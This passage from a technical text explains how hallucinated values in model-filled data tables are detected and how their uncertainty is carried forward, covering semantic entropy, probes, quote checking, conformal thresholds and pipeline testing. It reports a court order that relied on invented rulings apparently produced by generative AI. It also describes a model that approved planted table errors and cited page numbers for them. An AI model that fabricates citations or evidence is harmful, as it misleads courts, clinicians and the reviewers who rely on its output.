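Expressions of doubt can also be lost when one agent passes text to another. The closest measurement of this is the rewording experiment by von Recum and colleagues, in which a model that was supposed to preserve a text's content removed about half of its expressions of doubt. A summary for the next agent could easily do the same, for example by shortening "Possibly enlarged ventricles, compare with earlier scan" to "enlarged ventricles", which gives the next agent no reason to look for the earlier scan. The doubt is always lost if the findings are passed on in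 a table that allows only "yes" or "no".

### Invented rulings in a court order

A chain of people can pass on a fabrication in much the same way. In Shahid v. Esaam, a Georgia trial court refused a wife's request to reopen her divorce case, in an order that relied on two rulings that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, and the judge signed it. The Georgia Court of Appeals overturned the order in June 2025.

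On appeal, the wife pointed out the invented rulings, and the lawyer responded by citing 11 more that were either fabricated or irrelevant. The appeals judges wrote that the irregularities suggested the use of generative AI, but they did not establish which program had produced them. They sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500.

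## How false values are caught, and how their uncertainty can be carried forward

A search would have shown that the two rulings in the Georgia divorce order were invented. A program that fills in tables can run such checks automatically, starting before the model writes anything. Each check misses some errors, and several checks can miss the same ones.

### Supplying the source

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists several advantages of this method: hospitals can approve the sources in advance, readers can see where an answer came from, and the model can more safely decline to answer when the sources don't contain the information.

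Retrieval is most useful for a column that the model would otherwise fill from memory. The HalluHard results for models with web search show that retrieval doesn't ensure that the model reads the retrieved passages correctly.

The search can also miss the passage that matters. Suppose the software gives the model only the five passages from a patient's long file that best match "enlarged ventricles". If the radiologist wrote "ventriculomegaly", the medical term for the same thing, the search may skip that report. The model then enters "not stated" because none of the passages it received mentions the finding, even though the file does. Later checks against the same five passages won't reveal the mistake.

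*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a stricter system that returns only passages copied word for word from the sources. It can't invent a sentence, but it can pick the wrong passage. A model or a person still has to turn the passage into a table value, such as a number or a "yes".

### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently the next time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turns this idea into a measurement. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten. A second program groups answers that mean the same thing, which it tests by asking whether each answer implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

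SE = −Σ p · ln p

with the sum taken over all groups. Suppose a report gives a cyst's diameter as 25 mm in the findings and 20 mm in the conclusion, and a model extracts the diameter ten times.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p · ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | "25 mm" five times, "2.5 cm" twice | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 20 mm | "20 mm" twice | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Not stated | "not stated" once | 0.1 | 0.23 |

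The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Treating "25 mm" and "2.5 cm" as different answers would raise it to 1.22 and overstate the model's uncertainty. The full method also uses the model's token probabilities, but counting the answers works about as well.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few errors with them. The models therefore had to answer from memory, so the result is only indirect evidence about extraction.

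Some pipelines use a simpler rule. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) labels a number from a medical study "high confidence" only if every extraction attempt returned the same value, the source clearly refers to the right group of patients, and the model didn't have to calculate anything. Unanimous answers of "not reported" also count as agreement, which is sensible because an empty cell can also be right or wrong.

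### Why a repeated falsehood passes

Repeated sampling measures how widely a model's probabilities are spread, not whether its answer is true. If the model gives a wrong value a probability of 99%, all ten samples will contain that value about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and their entropy will be zero. A wrong value can get such a high probability when the training corpus repeats a misconception, or when a smudged 3 in a scanned report looks like an 8 every time.

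*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36–0.54, no better than guessing.

That failure follows almost directly from the definition, since the researchers had selected errors that don't vary. More worryingly, they found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a shrinking share of models' errors as they improve.

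*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested sampling as a way to catch extraction errors. GPT-4o read invoices and got 26.6% of 267 test fields wrong. Agreement between five samples predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.744, only slightly better than the average token probability (0.705) or the model's stated confidence (0.692).

Comparing the answers to two different prompts worked better than repeating the same prompt. One prompt asked for a particular field, which tends to make the model invent a value if the field is absent. The other asked for whatever values stood out in the document, which tends to make the model overlook some. A classifier based on whether the two answers matched had an AUROC of 0.828. One based on how clearly the text-recognition software could read the characters reached 0.896, and one that combined all the signals reached 0.928.

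Kumar, who works for a software company, trained the classifiers on 1,072 fields with known answers. Sampling needs no known answers, so the comparison favors the classifiers. Still, it suggests that many errors on scanned documents come from text that is hard to read. Legibility can't help identify errors in reports that are already digital text.

### Reading the network's activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether a statement is false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

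p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights learned from labeled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used a probe to check summaries. A separate "observer" model read an article followed by a sentence about it, and the probe used the observer's activations at the final full stop. The method therefore works even on sentences from commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see.

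With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the F1 score was 0.97 on one set of news articles and 0.99 on another. The scores would probably be lower in real use, because a version of GPT-4.1 wrote the false sentences on request by adding an invented detail. The score was 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, such as a story in which a bald man goes for a haircut. Misread records are probably more like these stories, since they often contain no new detail.

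Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the training examples using web search. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a probe that also adjusted the model slightly had 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes improve detection further.

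The better probe caught 72% of the false entities at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 entities, 50 of them false. The probe would catch 36 of the false ones but also flag 95 real ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. When Obeso and colleagues made models abstain after a warning, meaningfully reducing hallucination also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

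Their probes also target invented entities, not wrong relations between real ones. If a record gives the diameter of the wrong cyst, the number still appears in the report, so there is no invented entity to flag.

### Checking the quote behind each value

A pipeline can require the model to quote a passage for every value, and an ordinary program can then search the document for that passage. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) did this with descriptions of about 410,000 plants and animals. The model looked for traits such as toxicity and preferred water temperature, and left 37.5% of the cells empty. The program rejected 9.5% because the quote was not in the description, and only 0.09% because the value was outside the permitted list or range. A format check alone would therefore have accepted nearly all the unsupported entries.

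In an audit of 100 accepted values, the quote supported the value every time. But another language model had written the quoted descriptions. If that model invented a plant's toxicity, an accurate quote would still support the false value.

The check can also reject good values. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), a program looked for Gemini 2.5 Pro's quotes in the text of scientific papers and accepted any passage that was at least 80% similar. It found no match for 7.7% of the quotes, but this fell to 1.4% when the researchers excluded text about tables and figures. The paper counts all unmatched quotes as hallucinations, although many probably failed to match because software garbled the tables when converting the PDFs.

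A looser match avoids some of these rejections but can let wrong numbers through. "Cyst measuring 25 mm" and "cyst measuring 26 mm" differ in one character out of 20, so they are 95% similar. Numbers should therefore match exactly.

A value can still be wrong when its supporting quote is exact. GPT-4o, for example, correctly quoted a cyst report and then misread the phrase. Checking quotes also can't reveal a finding that the model missed, because a cell marked "not stated" has no passage to quote.

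### Rules and second models

Some values must agree with each other. For example, a solar cell's efficiency under standard light equals its voltage times its current density times its fill factor. If a record lists 1.10 volts, 24.0 milliamps per square centimeter and a fill factor of 0.80, the efficiency should be about 21.1%, and an entry of 12.1% means at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

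Lists of known items work similarly. The pipeline in *From Judgments to Issues* compares legal principles in its records with a list of accepted names and their variants. Free-text fields have no such list, and according to the paper, checking them would take another language model, which might also hallucinate.

Language models can be poor checkers. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a table that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a model to review it. The model flagged one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It approved all 40 cells in which the researchers had swapped rows or columns, and cited page numbers for them. The test was small and newer models would probably do better, but it shows that a model can invent evidence for a value it is asked to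 check.

It seems safer to have the second model extract the value without seeing the first answer, and let a program compare the two values. The second model should come from a different family. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in the study by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's activations also raised the AUROC of probes for detecting such errors from 0.69–0.86 to 0.79–0.93. But the models in that study answered questions from memory, and two models that read the same ambiguous report will probably agree on a wrong value more often.

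### What human reviewers notice

People can catch errors that no program recognizes, but the way a model writes affects how carefully they check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a Penn State University experiment. The more conversational a chatbot was, the less its users applied their usual suspicion of machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the answers helped restore some of that suspicion.

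*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 419 people that a warning about possible inaccuracies lowered trust in false answers without significantly lowering trust in true ones. A table has no conversational style, but a fluent explanation next to each value might affect reviewers in a similar way to that style, so it is probably better for them to read the source passage before the model's explanation.

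People can't review every cell in a large table, so pipelines often send them only the least certain ones. Kumar reports that sending reviewers 20% of the invoice fields would leave the rest 99.1% accurate. That can't be right for this test, because about 71 of the 267 fields were wrong and 20% is 53 fields. Even if all 53 were errors, about 18 would remain among the other 214, for an accuracy of at most 92%. The paper's abstract attributes the 99.1% to the "top confidence band", which is presumably a smaller group.

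Reviewers who see only doubtful cells will also never find the confident errors. They need a random sample of the other cells too.

### A separate code for "not stated"

Some cells will still be doubtful after these checks. Storing only the most likely value hides that doubt from everyone who uses the table later. The doubt is easiest to preserve when the document doesn't give a value.

Suppose 2,000 of a hospital's 10,000 reports don't mention the ventricles, mostly because they come from emergency scans after a head injury. The patients in these reports have a 12% risk of falling within a year. Another 7,800 reports rule out enlarged ventricles, and their patients have a 5% risk. If the table records "no" for enlarged ventricles in both groups, a predictive model that uses only this column will give all 9,800 patients a risk of 6.4%.

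With a second column that contains 1 for "not stated" and 0 otherwise, the predictive model can learn both risks, but it is then partly learning from the radiologists' habits. If the hospital introduces a template that requires a comment on the ventricles, the emergency patients will move into the "no" group and get a score of 5%, though their risk hasn't changed.

The extra column is less suitable for estimating the effect of the ventricles. In a regression with several variables, it can bias the other coefficients because it treats everyone with a missing value as alike.

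### Analyzing several versions of the table

When the document does contain evidence but the model's answers vary, a researcher can keep several of the answers. The model produces the whole table five times, the researcher runs the same analysis on each version, and the final estimate is the average. Statisticians developed this approach, called multiple imputation, for gaps in surveys. The variance of the pooled estimate is

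T = W + (1 + 1/m) · B

where m is the number of tables, W is the average of the squared standard errors from the separate analyses, and B is the variance of the estimates between tables.

In the example about falls, one table gave a risk difference of about 17 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. If five versions of the table give 16.0, 18.5, 14.5, 17.0 and 19.0, their average is 17.0 and B is about 3.4, so T is 5.8 + 1.2 × 3.4, or about 9.8. The pooled standard error is the square root of T, about 3.1 points.

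The wider 95% interval reflects more of the uncertainty, but it still ends below 24 points and so misses the true difference of 25 in that example. Pooling adds the uncertainty that appears as variation between the tables. It doesn't correct errors shared by every table, or the weakening that random errors cause within each one. Removing such bias requires gold labels and a correction like those used for regression estimates.

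A pipeline that always picks the most probable token will produce five nearly identical tables, which makes B close to zero and the data look certain. The model should resample a whole record at a time, because mixing cells from different samples would hide errors that several cells share, such as those caused by describing the wrong cyst.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods use gold values to choose a threshold that limits errors at a stated rate. For n reports with gold values, the researcher calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right value, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If α is the permitted error rate, the threshold is the result in position

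k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 reports and a permitted rate of 5%, this is the 476th result. Suppose it is 0.70. For each new report, the program then keeps every value with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives "no" 95%, only "no" remains. If it gives "no" 60% and "yes" 40%, both remain and a person decides.

On average, the values kept will include the right one for at least 95% of new reports. A new report that resembles the other 500 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 501, so its chance of being in the first 476 places is 476/501, or just over 95%. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will leave more cases undecided.

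The guarantee limits errors to 5% across all reports, but the error rate can be higher within a group of them. If 80% of the reports end up with a single value and the rest keep both "yes" and "no", all the errors are among the single values, because keeping both always includes the right answer. Up to 6.25% of the single values could then be wrong. For a finding present in only 2% of reports, a program could enter "no" every time and still meet the 5% limit while missing every patient who has it.

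Separate thresholds for reports with and without the finding would prevent this. At a 5% limit, the formula needs at least 19 gold examples of each kind. Because the finding is so rare, getting 19 reports that contain it would mean checking about 950 randomly chosen reports.

A hospital can also measure errors among the accepted values directly. It fixes a threshold, then has people check 300 randomly chosen values that passed it. If they find no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If they find three, the upper bound rises to about 2.6%.

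All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. A different hospital, a new report template or an updated language model can break that assumption without visible sign, so each change requires new gold values. Checking only the easiest reports at the start would also break it.

### Replacing values to test the whole pipeline

An error rate doesn't measure how much the errors affect the final decision. To measure that, a hospital can have people establish the correct values for a sample of patients, then run the rest of the pipeline once with the model's values and once with the correct ones. If nothing else changes, any difference in the decisions comes from the values. When a later step also uses a language model, the hospital should run the pipeline twice with the original model's values to see how much the decisions vary by chance. Song and colleagues'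 test with corrected cancer summaries was a small version of this.

In the falls example, a nurse visits everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Using gold values would remove 98 of the 294 visits and add four for patients whose finding the model had missed. A random sample of 500 patients would contain only about five of these 102 changes, too few for a good estimate.

Checking 150 of the "yes" entries and 350 of the "no" entries would be more informative. About 50 of the 150 "yes" entries would turn out to be invented. Since the sample covers roughly half of all "yes" entries, that implies about 98 unnecessary visits in total. The reviewers would probably find no missed cases among the 350 "no" entries, but there could still be about 80 in the full table.

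If the predictive model learned from false values, the hospital has to replace the values used for training as well as those used for prediction. Otherwise the model gives every "yes" the same low score, so if the limit for a visit is 25%, nobody gets one with either set of values and the test finds no difference. Refitted on gold values, the model would put the risk for a "yes" at about 30%, and 200 patients would get a visit. The 100 or so confirmed cases in the sample would place that risk only between roughly 21% and 39%, which is on both sides of the limit, so a decision that depends on the limit would need more confirmed cases.
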